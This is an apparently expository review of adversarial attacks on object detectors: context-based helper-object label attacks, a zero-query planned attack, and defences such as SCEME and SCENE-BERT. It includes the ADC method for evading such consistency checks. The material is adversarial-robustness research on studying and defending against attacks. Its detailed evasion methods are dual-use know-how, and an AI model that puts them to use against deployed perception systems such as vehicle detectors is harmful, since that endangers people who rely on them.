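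The attacker first uses objects that are already in the photograph. When these run out, the attacker invents helpers, using the averages from the distance and size graphs to place and size them. Suppose that chairs in photographs with tables are on average 0.2 diagonals from the table, 0.24 diagonals high and 0.16 diagonals wide. In the 500 by 375 photograph, the invented chair gets a box 150 pixels high and 100 wide, centred 125 pixels from the victim object. The distance graph contains no directions, so the chair could end up floating above the table. The averages can also describe an untypical chair, for example if most chairs are either large and close to the table or small and far from it.

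The example that Cai and colleagues use to explain the method starts from a photograph of two birds. The attacker wants the detector to label the lower one as a table. The plan grows by one helper at each attempt:

| Attempt | Lower bird (victim) | Upper bird | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dining table | Bird | None |
| 2 | Dining table | Chair | None |
| 3 | Dining table | Chair | Chair |

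The first plan combines a table and a bird, which hardly ever appear together in VOC. The second replaces the remaining bird with a chair, the object that most often appears with a table, and the third adds another chair.

### Computing the perturbation and testing it

The attack plan contains only labels, so the attacker adds a box and a confidence score for each object to get a complete desired output, O′. As in TOG, the attacker then computes the perturbation by treating O′ as the correct annotation and lowering the detector's training loss with targeted I-FGSM steps.

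This loss has a term for every object, even when the plan has no helpers. In the first attempt on the birds, the loss pushes the lower bird's label towards "dining table" and holds the upper bird's label at "bird".

To make the result less specific to one detector, Cai and colleagues use Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together as surrogates and lower a weighted sum of their losses:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_1 + \alpha_2 L_2, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

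The weights balance the two detectors' losses. If one loss is typically 2 and the other 8, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 bring both to 1.6. With equal weights, the second detector's loss would dominate the gradient, and the perturbation might work only on that detector.

The attacker submits the perturbed image to the black-box detector, which returns labels and boxes but no scores. If the detector assigns the target label to the victim object, the attack ends. Otherwise, the attacker adds a helper object to the plan, computes a new perturbation and tries again. With at most five helpers, there are at most six attempts.

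This feedback only determines when to stop, and the gradients come entirely from the surrogates. Six queries is very few compared with the hundreds or thousands that a query-based attack may need. Still, an attacker with no access to the detector's output could not run the loop. Later attacks, including the one in the follow-up, choose a complete plan in advance, so they need no feedback.

### Results on six black-box detectors

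Cai and colleagues tested the attack on 500 photographs from VOC and 500 from COCO, each with two to six objects. For each photograph, they randomly picked a target label that was not already in the image. The six black-box detectors were RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor, DETR and Deformable DETR. They counted an attack as successful if the detector assigned the target label to a box that overlapped the victim object with an IoU above 0.3.

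They compared three kinds of plan. The baseline changes only the victim object, the second adds helpers with random labels and locations, and the third uses the context graphs. The table shows the fooling rate for each, averaged over the six detectors.

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Victim only | Random helpers | Context-chosen helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 10 | 17.6% | 26.7% | 29.2% |
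| VOC | 20 | 28.9% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| VOC | 30 | 34.5% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| COCO | 10 | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| COCO | 20 | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% |
| COCO | 30 | 21.8% | 31.4% | 34.9% |

On average over the six rows, random helpers raise the fooling rate by 9.1 points, and choosing them by context adds another 3.8. Random helpers account for about 70% of the total gain, but the split varies a lot. On COCO, context accounts for half of the gain at a budget of 10 but only about a fifth at a budget of 20.

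Context has a small but fairly consistent advantage over random helpers, appearing in 34 of the 36 combinations of detector, dataset and budget. Random helpers did better only for DETR on COCO at a budget of 20, by 0.2 points, and for FreeAnchor on COCO at a budget of 30, by 1.6 points. With 500 photographs, a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 3-point difference on a single detector could easily be chance. The 36 comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same photographs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern.

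Helpers also raised success on the surrogates. On VOC at a budget of 10, average success on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 was 46.9% with the victim only, 60.8% with random helpers and 65.7% with context-chosen helpers. Choosing helpers by context instead of at random gave a relative increase of 8% on the surrogates and 9% on the black-box detectors. It therefore strengthened the attack on both groups of detectors, with little sign that it helped transfer in particular. At budgets of 20 and 30 on VOC, the relative increase was larger on the black-box detectors (13% and 11%) than on the surrogates (5% and 4%), which fits the context explanation better.

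Cai and colleagues show examples of the baseline failing in two ways. In one, the attacker wants RetinaNet to label a person as a bird, but the detector still reports a person. In the other, the attacker wants it to label a cow as a sofa, but the detector finds nothing near the cow. RetinaNet did label the cow as a sofa when the attack plan also changed the labels of a person and another cow to chair. Cai and colleagues do not report how often each failure occurred or how often changing helper objects corrected it.

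The surrogates and the black-box detectors had more in common than an attacker could normally expect. Cai and colleagues took the models from MMDetection, all trained on the same COCO images. The black-box detectors were also designs from 2017 to 2021, and Winter and colleagues have since tested wrong-label attacks on newer detectors.

### Six attempts against one

The baseline is the first step of the loop, the plan with no helpers, so it gets only one attempt. A plan with helpers gets up to six attempts, including the baseline's, and counts as successful if any of them works. The helper plans could therefore hardly have scored lower than the baseline, even if the helpers were useless.

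Extra attempts could matter even if each one rarely succeeds. On VOC at a budget of 10, the baseline fails in 82.4% of cases. If each of five further attempts succeeded, for whatever reason, in only 3% of the cases still remaining, the failure rate would fall to 82.4% × 0.97⁵ = 70.8%. The success rate would then be 29.2%, the same as the context-chosen helpers achieved. Each new plan produces a somewhat different perturbation, and some of these may work by luck on images where the first narrowly failed.

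A fairer baseline would also allow six attempts, each changing only the victim object. Repeating the same computation would give the same image, so the attacker would have to vary something between attempts, such as PGD's random starting point. Cai and colleagues do not include this comparison.

The plans with random helpers go through the same loop, so extra attempts cannot explain why context-chosen helpers do better. The 3.8-point difference between them is therefore better evidence about context than the full 12.8 points. But the random plans also put helpers in random places, so some of the difference could come from better placement rather than the labels.

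The same problem affects the results on the number of helpers. A plan with up to five helpers includes all the attempts made with fewer, so the fooling rate cannot fall as more helpers are allowed. Cai and colleagues find that it rises steeply with the first few helpers and levels off at four or five, almost doubling in some cases. On VOC at a budget of 30, for example, the fooling rate on DETR went from 20.4% with no helpers to 40.2% with up to five.

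In the follow-up, Cai and colleagues tested a similar loop with Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate and a budget of 10. Cumulative success on RetinaNet rose from 14.8% to 21.6%, 27.0%, 31.4%, 34.2% and 35.8%, with each step adding less than the one before. An attack counted as a success only if the detected labels were also consistent with one another, so a new helper object could turn a failure into a success without improving the attack on the victim object.

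Cai and colleagues expect too many helpers to weaken the effect on the victim object, because all the changes share one perturbation budget. Their experiment cannot detect this because the loop stops and records a success once a plan works. If a plan with two helpers worked on an image, the loop would never test whether a plan with five failed. To find the best number, an experimenter would have to run each plan once with a fixed number of helpers.

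### Why random helpers might work

Context may explain part of the gain from random helpers. According to the context explanation, the objects around a bird support the label "bird". In VOC, 82% of the pairs that involve a bird are pairs of birds, so turning the second bird into a bus removes that support, even though a bus does not suggest a table. The explanation therefore predicts that random helpers should work fairly well and that well-chosen ones should work better, which matches the results. But extra attempts would also produce a gain from random helpers by luck, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

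Comparing detectors gives a rough test of whether helpers work mainly by changing the information a detector extracts about the other objects. If they do, attacks on DETR and Deformable DETR might benefit most, because the object queries in these detectors attend to each other. The table averages each detector's results over both datasets and all three budgets.

| Black-box detector | Victim only | Random helpers | Context-chosen helpers |
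|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 17.8% | 24.0% | 26.6% |
| Libra R-CNN | 15.2% | 22.1% | 27.3% |
| FoveaBox | 26.2% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| FreeAnchor | 32.9% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| DETR | 10.8% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| Deformable DETR | 29.0% | 41.2% | 46.0% |

The two transformer detectors gain the most from random helpers, averaging 11.1 points against 8.0 for the other four, as one would expect if attention passed the effect of losing the original companion objects on to the victim. However, the further gain from context-chosen labels is almost the same in both groups, at 4.3 and 3.5 points, and Libra R-CNN, a two-stage detector, has the largest. With only two transformer detectors, this comparison is at most a hint.

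Cai and colleagues measured success on the victim object alone, so their results also do not show how often the black-box detector relabelled the upper bird or reported the invented chair. This matters because a chair that exists only in the surrogates' output cannot support a table in the black-box detector's output. If a helper transferred about as often as the victim object did in the baseline, then on VOC at a budget of 10 it would take on its planned label less than a fifth of the time. The perturbation could still weaken the features of the original companions without changing their labels. The helpers would then work more by removing evidence for the victim's old label than by adding evidence for the new one.

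### Helpers that carry the target label

Because the IoU threshold is lenient, an attack could also count as successful without changing the victim object's label. Suppose the two birds sit side by side, each in a box 100 pixels square, and the second box is 50 pixels to the right of the first. The boxes share 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. If a helper plan changes the second bird's label to the target label, its box meets the success criterion for the first bird, the victim, even if the detector still labels the victim as a bird.

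Cai and colleagues chose target labels that were absent from the photograph partly to avoid this kind of miscounting, but a helper can also be given the target label. Objects of the same class often appear together, so an attacker using context will often draw the target label for a helper. The chance is 86% for sheep and 82% for birds but only 4% for dining tables, and it averages about 36% over the 20 VOC classes. If labels in the random plans are drawn evenly from the same 20 classes, the chance is only 5%. Over five helpers, the chance that at least one gets the target label is about 76% with context and 23% without.

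Several of the successes shown in the paper are of this type. One plan adds a second bird to help turn a person into a bird, and another adds a doughnut to help turn a stop sign into a doughnut. These examples don't show that the wrong box was counted, and an invented helper at an average distance will often be too far from the victim object to overlap it enough to count. Cai and colleagues do not report how many attacks would still succeed under a stricter threshold, or how many would succeed if the old label also had to disappear.

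Repeating the target label could also help because, when two objects overlap or touch, the same pixels affect both. If the attacker wants one to become a table and the other to stay a bird, the gradients for the shared pixels may conflict. In the follow-up, Cai and colleagues observed that giving a close or overlapping object any label other than the target made the attack less successful, so they assigned the target label to every object whose IoU with the victim object was 0.3 or more. This improves the attack but worsens the problem with the threshold, because almost any such neighbour that takes on the target label would satisfy the original criterion by itself.

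Most of the remaining helpers are labelled "person", which makes up another 36% of an average row, so about 70% of the labels drawn for VOC are either "person" or the target label. Since many of the photographs already contain people, some plans will leave a person labelled as a person. Such a helper uses none of the perturbation budget, whereas a random label would nearly always require a change. Choosing labels by context may therefore produce easier plans as well as more plausible scenes.

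Bao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GLOW*, independently compared the 2022 method with three simpler plans, giving each a single attempt, no feedback and a perturbation budget of 30. On COCO they attacked DETR with perturbations from Faster R-CNN, and on VOC they attacked RetinaNet with perturbations from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Success again required the target label at an IoU above 0.3, and the detected classes also had to pass a co-occurrence check. The figures below are averages over three ways of choosing the target label.

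| Plan | DETR on COCO | RetinaNet on VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 15.7% | 19.7% |
| Random labels for the other objects | 20.0% | 17.7% |
| Labels chosen by the 2022 method | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Target label for every object | 31.0% | 21.0% |

On VOC, the 2022 method's advantage over the baseline disappears when both get only one attempt. On COCO, the advantage is still 11 points, so extra attempts cannot fully explain it. Part of it may come from the co-occurrence check. A plan that changes only the victim object can succeed in changing its label and still fail the check, because the new label does not fit with the other labels in the scene.

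Giving every object the target label did better than the 2022 method on both datasets and for all three ways of choosing the label. This approach doesn't use a co-occurrence matrix, and for many classes it would produce an implausible scene, though a scene of only birds or only sheep would be plausible. Its success suggests that a good part of the 2022 method's effect comes from helpers that share the target label. These helpers could work by supplying boxes that meet the lenient criterion or by reducing conflicts between gradients, and neither depends on the detector using information about which classes usually appear together. An experiment could test this by drawing helper labels from the same row of the matrix but excluding the target label.

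### Context counted from a different dataset

An attacker may not know which images a detector was trained on, so it matters whether the co-occurrence matrix is similar across datasets. Cai and colleagues compared the matrices from VOC and COCO for the 20 classes the datasets share, and found that the Pearson correlation between each class's two rows averaged 0.90. They conclude that an attacker can use either dataset's graphs in place of the other's.

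The correlation is less informative than it looks, because "person" is the largest entry in many rows. In the VOC matrix, people make up 73% of the row for horses and 67% of the row for motorbikes. These two rows have a correlation of 0.93, although horses appear with cows and sheep, and motorbikes with cars and buses. Two rows can therefore have a correlation of 0.90 even when the less common objects in them, which distinguish a farm from a street, are completely different.

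The attack results are better evidence on this point. For the VOC photographs, Cai and colleagues built the context graphs from VOC, but the detectors were trained on COCO. Context-chosen helpers still beat random ones by 4.3 points on average, compared with 3.2 points on COCO, where the detectors and the context graphs came from the same training photographs. Any benefit from context-chosen labels evidently doesn't depend on an exact match between the attacker's context graphs and the detector's training data. However, both datasets consist of everyday photographs, and Cai and colleagues did not try the attack on a domain with very different combinations of objects.

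## Context-consistency checks and attacks planned without queries

The co-occurrence patterns that help an attacker choose helper objects can also help a defender. If a detector reports a boat next to a stop sign, the combination is suspicious even when both detections have high confidence. A context-consistency check flags images with such combinations as possible attacks. The group at the University of California, Riverside, that developed the helper-object attack also built two of these checks, then designed attacks to evade them.

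### SCEME and its context profiles

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SCEME, a check that works alongside a trained Faster R-CNN. It connects each region the detector proposes to all the others and to a node for the whole image. Two small recurrent networks then update each region's features, one using a message from the other regions and the other using a message from the whole scene, much as in Structure Inference Net.

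Each recurrent network has two gates, vectors that control how much of the message to let in and how much of the region's own features to keep. The context profile of a region is

$$x = [r, \gamma_{u1}, \gamma_{u2}, \gamma_{r1}, \gamma_{r2}]$$

where r contains the region's own features and the four γ vectors are the gates. Since the gates depend on both the region and the messages it receives, they carry information about its surroundings.

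For each class, Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary profiles of one class reconstructs similar profiles well and unusual ones badly. If an attack makes the detector label a stop sign beside a zebra crossing as a speed limit sign, SCEME passes the region's profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs. That autoencoder was trained on few or no profiles of signs beside zebra crossings, so the reconstruction error is high and SCEME flags the region.

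Li and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked region gets a higher error than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For wrong-label attacks, SCEME's AUC was 0.938 on VOC and 0.959 on COCO. Without the gates, using only the region's own features, it was 0.866 and 0.901.

Most of this performance therefore doesn't depend on the explicit context in the gates. Li and colleagues point out that the region's own features include some context through their receptive fields. But those features also describe the object's appearance, which may not match the new label. Other objects evidently aren't essential either, because the AUC on VOC was 0.927 for images with one object and 0.912 for images with six. A simpler check based only on co-occurrence statistics did much worse, with AUCs of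 0.675 on VOC and 0.605 on COCO.

A high AUC can still mean many false alarms or many missed attacks. Li and colleagues also measured how many of 1,000 perturbed stop signs the check caught at several false-alarm rates:

| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME | 54% | 74% | 89% | 93% |
| SCEME without the gates | 33% | 64% | 83% | 91% |

Context helps most when the defender can tolerate few false alarms. But these rates are per region, and an image contains many regions. With 20 clean regions and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, if the errors are independent. Errors in overlapping regions are probably correlated, which would lower this figure. Reducing the rate to 0.1% per region lowers the 18% to 2%, but SCEME then misses almost half of the attacked stop signs.

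### A language model for detected objects

SCEME needs the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so it cannot work with a detector such as YOLO. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes SCENE-BERT, a check that needs only the final list of detections. It divides the image into a three-by-three grid and turns each detection into a "word" that combines its class with its grid cell, so the detections in an image form a sentence. VOC has 20 classes, which gives a vocabulary of 180 words across the nine cells.

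Yin and colleagues trained a language model on the correct labels of ordinary photographs. During training, the model learned to predict hidden words from the others in the sentence. To check a new image, SCENE-BERT hides each detection in turn and records the confidence that the model gives to the hidden word. The lowest of these values is the consistency score of the image:

$$c = \min_i f(w_i \mid \text{all the other words})$$

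Suppose a detector reports a bus, a traffic light and a sofa in a street scene, but the sofa is really a car. The model might give the bus a confidence of 0.3, the traffic light 0.2 and the sofa 0.001. The image's score is then the lowest of the three, 0.001, which is low enough to raise an alarm.

The next table shows AUCs for whole images with Faster R-CNN as the detector. Feature squeezing, which ignores context, compares the detector's output before and after reducing the number of colours and smoothing the image.

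| Check | VOC: wrong label | VOC: vanished object | VOC: invented object | COCO: wrong label | COCO: vanished object | COCO: invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

SCENE-BERT's results for wrong labels show that the detected classes and their rough positions are fairly informative. These results are not directly comparable with the weak co-occurrence baseline above, because Yin and colleagues left out images with only one object. SCENE-BERT does little better than guessing on vanished objects in COCO, where photographs contain 7.7 objects on average. If one person disappears from a crowd, the list of remaining objects is still plausible.

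The context-consistency check also misses wrong labels that fit the scene. Yin and colleagues give the example of a bus labeled as a car, and argue that such errors matter less because an autonomous vehicle would still avoid the bus. The argument is weaker for road signs. If a stop sign is labeled as a yield sign, the label still fits the junction, but the vehicle may not stop.

### Optimising against the check

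These tests used attacks that made no attempt to pass the check. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, gave the attacker full knowledge of both Faster R-CNN and SCEME. The attacker cannot simply add SCEME's error to the loss, because the choice of autoencoder depends on the predicted class and the autoencoders are separate from the detector. ADC therefore works in three steps:

1. It perturbs the image with ordinary signed-gradient steps until the detector assigns the target label.
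2. It extracts the context profiles f and changes them slightly, without touching the image, to lower their reconstruction errors. This gives a new set of profiles f*.
3. It perturbs the image again so that the detector produces these new profiles and keeps the target label.

The third step minimises

$$\sum_i L_{reg}(f_i, f_i^*) + \beta L_{cls}(P_C, C^*)$$

where L_reg measures the difference between the current and desired profiles, and L_cls the difference between the predicted class probabilities P_C and the attack plan's labels C*. Yin and colleagues set β to 1 and the perturbation budget to 10. They used ten updates in the first step and only one in each of the others.

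They also set SCEME's threshold so that it flagged 10% of clean images. The table gives results for wrong-label attacks, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

| Dataset and attack | Fooled the detector | Passed the check, if the detector was fooled | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ordinary attack | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19.3% |
| VOC, ADC | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80.2% |
| VOC, ADC with the attacker's own models | 88.1% | 92.3% | 81.3% |
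| COCO, ordinary attack | 93.1% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| COCO, ADC | 86.9% | 83.7% | 72.7% |
| COCO, ADC with the attacker's own models | 76.3% | 83.9% | 63.9% |

On VOC, successful ADC images pass the check about as often as clean images. The rows for the attacker's own models are from a test where the attacker trained a separate detector and SCEME on different photographs. Using these models hardly reduced the attack's success on VOC, so keeping the weights secret gives SCEME little protection. But the attacker's models had the same design as the defender's and were trained on similar data, which made transfer easier than between unrelated detectors.

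ADC sometimes created helper objects even though no plan listed them. When the target label for a car was "TV monitor", the detector also reported a table in the parking lot. When the target was "bicycle", it reported a person on top of the supposed bicycle.

Yin and colleagues also confined the perturbation to the victim object's box. On VOC, the share of attacks that fooled the detector fell from 88.6% to 66.7%, which they attribute to the context outside the box. Among the attacks that fooled the detector, the share that passed the check barely changed on VOC, at 88.7%, and rose on COCO. Changes outside the box seem to have helped the attack fool the detector more than they helped it pass the check. But confining the perturbation also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change, so the test does not isolate the effect of context.

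### One attack plan, submitted once

ADC needs detailed knowledge of the defence. The zero-query attack by Cai and colleagues, from the follow-up paper that also gave the VOC co-occurrence matrix, instead assumes that the attacker knows which classes the defender expects to find together. The attacker receives no output from the black-box detector and submits only one perturbed image.

The check in this experiment is simpler than SCEME. Cai and colleagues treat the co-occurrence matrix as a graph with a node for each class and an edge between any two classes that appear together in at least one training photograph. A list of detected objects passes if its classes form a fully connected subgraph, meaning that there is an edge between every pair. A stricter version requires

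$$G_{ij} > \eta \quad \text{for every pair of detected classes } i \text{ and } j$$

where G_ij is the pair's count in the co-occurrence matrix and η is a threshold.

The check only tests whether each pair of classes appears together in some photograph, so three classes can pass even if no photograph contains all three. It also cannot detect a missing object, because removing a class from a fully connected group leaves the remaining classes fully connected.

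Many attack plans can pass this check, but some are easier to carry out than others. The attacker therefore prepares a second table, the perturbation success probability matrix M. Its entry M(i, j) is the probability that an attack on the surrogate changes an object's label from class i to class j. The attacker measures these probabilities in advance for a particular surrogate, attack algorithm and perturbation budget.

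To make a plan, the attacker lists the set T of labels that co-occur with the target label. Each other object in the photograph, of class a, then receives the label

$$\ell^* = \underset{b \in T}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; M(a,b)$$

An object close to the victim is an exception and receives the target label, as in the loop with feedback.

### A worked example with three objects

One photograph that Cai and colleagues show contains a sofa, a chair and a TV monitor. The attacker wants the detector to label the sofa as a bicycle. Suppose that T contains four labels and that the success matrix has these entries, which are invented for illustration:

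| Current label | Bicycle | Person | Car | TV monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 70% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| TV monitor | 50% | 75% | 45% | 95% |

The highest value for the chair is "person". For the TV monitor, it is "TV monitor", so that label stays the same. The full plan is bicycle, person and TV monitor. The check examines the pairs bicycle and person, bicycle and TV monitor, and person and TV monitor. All three have an edge, so the list passes.

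The attack used this plan on the actual photograph, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. RetinaNet, the black-box detector, output all three planned labels. On the same photograph, the earlier attack with feedback planned two bicycles and a TV monitor on its third attempt, but RetinaNet did not detect the sofa. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the success matrix, though one photograph is not enough to establish this.

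The procedure ensures that each helper's label co-occurs with the target label, but not that the helpers' labels co-occur with one another. If the target label is "person", one helper's label might change to "cow" and another's to "boat". Both classes appear with people, but the two may never appear together in the training photographs. The check would then reject the image even if every label changed as planned.

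An attacker could fix this by comparing whole combinations of labels. Cai and colleagues mention that the attacker could maximise either the average or the lowest success probability in a plan. In their procedure, the attacker picks each label independently, so choosing the label with the highest success probability each time maximises both. The two options would lead to different plans only if the labels also had to fit with one another.

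### Results with and without feedback

Cai and colleagues attacked 500 VOC photographs with two to six objects each. They counted an attack as a success only if the black-box detector gave the victim object the target label and the full list of detections passed the context-consistency check. The table compares four kinds of plan computed on Faster R-CNN. The context-agnostic plan gives the other objects random labels. The last plan in each group is the loop with up to five rounds of feedback.

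| Budget | Attack plan | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Context-agnostic | 35.4% | 27.4% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| 30 | Victim only | 66.2% | 34.2% | 35.0% | 37.8% |
| 30 | Zero-query with success matrix | 93.0% | 49.2% | 57.2% | 54.0% |
| 30 | Up to five rounds of feedback | 96.2% | 61.2% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| 10 | Context-agnostic | 30.4% | 13.8% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
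| 10 | Victim only | 48.2% | 14.8% | 14.0% | 20.2% |
| 10 | Zero-query with success matrix | 70.6% | 23.2% | 27.4% | 28.2% |
| 10 | Up to five rounds of feedback | 85.2% | 35.8% | 40.2% | 46.2% |

The zero-query attack is more effective than the older attack with feedback only if the older attack gets few attempts, although the group's web page at UC Riverside (2022) describes the zero-query attack as "even more effective." At a budget of 30, the zero-query attack beat three attempts of the older attack on RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN but not on FoveaBox. At a budget of 10, it lost to three attempts on all three detectors.

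The success matrix contributed little. At a budget of 30, the average success rate on the black-box detectors was 53.5% with the matrix and 51.7% when the attacker picked labels at random from T. At a budget of 10, the averages were 26.3% and 23.0%. The matrix also takes a lot of computation. VOC has 380 pairs of different classes and COCO has 6,320, and the attacker has to measure them again for every surrogate and budget.

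A plausible list of labels does not protect an attack's pixel changes from mild JPEG compression, a common defence that ignores context. At a budget of 30, compression lowered the zero-query average success rate modestly, from 53.5% to 49.2%. At a budget of 10, the rate fell from 26.3% to 17.4%, a drop of about a third.

### How much of the gain is a gain in transfer

The zero-query plan succeeded almost twice as often as the context-agnostic plan on the black-box detectors, but much of that difference came from the context-consistency check. In one example, the context-agnostic plan changed the labels of three chairs, including the victim, to dog, bus and bird, but the check rejected that combination.

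This effect is large on the surrogate, where transfer plays no part. The context-agnostic plan succeeded on only 35.4% of images there, compared with 93.0% for the zero-query plan. When the budget was raised to 50, the context-agnostic plan's success rate fell slightly to 34.0%. A larger budget should have helped if the perturbation had been too weak, so the context-consistency check was probably the main obstacle.

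The victim-only plan is a better baseline for measuring transfer, though the check penalises it too. If helpers specifically improve transfer, they should increase success by a larger factor on the black-box detectors than on the surrogate. The table shows the zero-query success rate divided by the victim-only rate at a budget of 30.

| Photographs | Surrogate | Factor on the surrogate | Average factor on the black-box detectors |
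|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Faster R-CNN | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| VOC | Libra R-CNN | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 1.21 | 1.46 |

The results are mixed, as the black-box detectors benefited more with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate but less with Libra R-CNN. Success on Faster R-CNN was close to its ceiling with the zero-query plan, which limits how large its improvement factor could be. A clear answer would require the share of victim objects that took the target label, whether or not the list passed the check, but Cai and colleagues report only the combined rate.

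The combined rate also includes cases in which helpers did not support the target label. In one successful attack from the loop with feedback, the plan was to have a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person all labelled as boats. The black-box detector labelled the dog and the sofa as boats but missed the cat and the person. Its list of detections contained only boats, so it passed the consistency check. A perturbation can therefore pass the check by hiding the other objects from the detector instead of getting them relabelled.

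### When the attacker and the defender use different context

In the zero-query experiment, the attacker and defender use the same co-occurrence graph. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely realistic, since a defender may have different data, classes or ideas of context. ADC's test with separately trained models suggests that an attacker can sometimes succeed without the defender's exact model, but both sides in that test used SCEME. None of the experiments covered here tests an attack planned from a co-occurrence graph against SCEME or SCENE-BERT.

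Such a plan might fail because of factors that the pairwise check does not include. SCENE-BERT also uses the positions of objects, so a plausible set of labels in odd positions could score badly. SCEME uses features of the region and its surroundings, which a new label does not necessarily change.

Even two pairwise checks could disagree if they were built from different datasets. The high correlation between the VOC and COCO matrices depends mainly on common pairs, such as people and horses, while the check depends on whether rare pairs appear at all. If a single VOC photograph contains both a cow and a boat, the VOC graph has an edge between them. A graph from another dataset might lack that edge, but this would barely change the correlation between the two matrices.

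Rare object pairs also cause false alarms on unattacked images. SCENE-BERT flagged an unattacked photograph of a person lying on a cow, with a boat in the scene. The pairwise check with η = 0 would also flag it if no training photograph contained both a boat and a cow. Every training photograph passes this check by construction, so its false-alarm rate must be measured on new photographs. Cai and colleagues do not report one.

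Crowded scenes make the problem worse because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of classes. An image with three classes has three pairs, and one with eight classes has 28. If each genuine pair had a 0.5% chance of being absent from the graph, independently of the others, the check would wrongly flag 1.5% of three-class images and 13% of eight-class images. The detector's ordinary mistakes would add more false alarms, since one false detection can introduce an unlikely pair.

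Yin and colleagues suggest in the SCENE-BERT paper that more training data would reduce false alarms. For the pairwise check, more data would also make attacks easier. Each unusual photograph adds edges and never removes any, so a very large dataset could connect almost every pair of classes. The defender can raise η to compensate, but this again excludes rare genuine scenes.

Even a moderate false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack and the check flags 10% of clean images, as SCEME did in the ADC experiments. In 10,000 images, the check would raise about 1,000 false alarms and detect at most one attack. A vehicle that processes ten images per second would get a false alarm every second on average. Combining evidence from successive frames might reduce the number of false alarms, but these experiments used single photographs.

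### Comparing detection with segmentation

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, August 2026) describes a defence that runs an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object, on the same image. It flags the image when the two models disagree too much. The defence doesn't check whether objects belong together, so it avoids the problem of unusual scenes. If both models report a boat and a cow, it accepts them.

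A detection counts as consistent if both models give it the same label and their boxes overlap with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. If m detections are consistent, and the two models report N_det and N_seg objects, the consistency score simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2m}{N_{det}+N_{seg}}$$

For example, if each model reports ten objects and nine match, the score is 18/20 = 0.9. If an attack makes the detector report 30 objects while the segmentation model still reports ten, and only four match, the score falls to 8/40 = 0.2.

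Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving photographs, using PGD with a budget of 16 to increase one model's loss. The AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and reached 0.999 for the best. The best pairs had similar designs and backbones, although attacks transfer more easily between such models. The perturbation caused errors in both models, but the false objects differed, so their outputs still disagreed.

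They also tested attackers who know about the defence and have full access to both models. The joint attack in the table increases the losses of both models at once. The adaptive attack also rewards similarity between the models' object proposals.

| Attack | Detector's mAP | Segmentation model's mAP | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
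| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack brought the models' outputs closer together, but the defence still detected it with an AUC of 0.95, even when the attack put nearly all the weight on consistency. This shows that the defence withstands one informed attack, though Chen and colleagues say that a better loss might make the attack more effective.

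All of these attacks are designed to cause as many errors as possible, which makes disagreement easy to find. A wrong-label attack on a single object is much harder to detect with this score. Suppose both models correctly identify the same ten objects, and an attack changes one label in the detector's output without affecting the segmentation model. Nine detections still match, so the score is 0.9, almost the same as the average for clean images. To notice the attack, the defender would have to examine disagreements object by object, including every ordinary disagreement between the two models.

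## Attacks that disturb context or learn it from multi-object images

An attack plan built from a co-occurrence matrix represents context as a list of labels. Other attacks disturb the pixels or features around an object, and one is designed to make the surroundings resemble those of the target label. Two more train a network on photographs with several objects so that it learns useful patterns on its own.

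Any of these attacks could succeed for reasons unrelated to context, because attacking the surroundings usually means changing more pixels or adding a term to the loss. An experiment isolates the effect of context only if it holds these other factors constant.

### A patch that touches no object

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, hid objects from the detector YOLOv2 without changing any of the objects' pixels. They used an adversarial patch, which replaces a small area of the image and can take any pixel values, so no perturbation budget applies. The patch was 100 pixels square and sat in the top-left corner of a 416 by 416 image, covering just under 6% of it. The attacked image is

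$$x' = x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m$$

where x is the original image, z is the patch, m is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies corresponding pixels.

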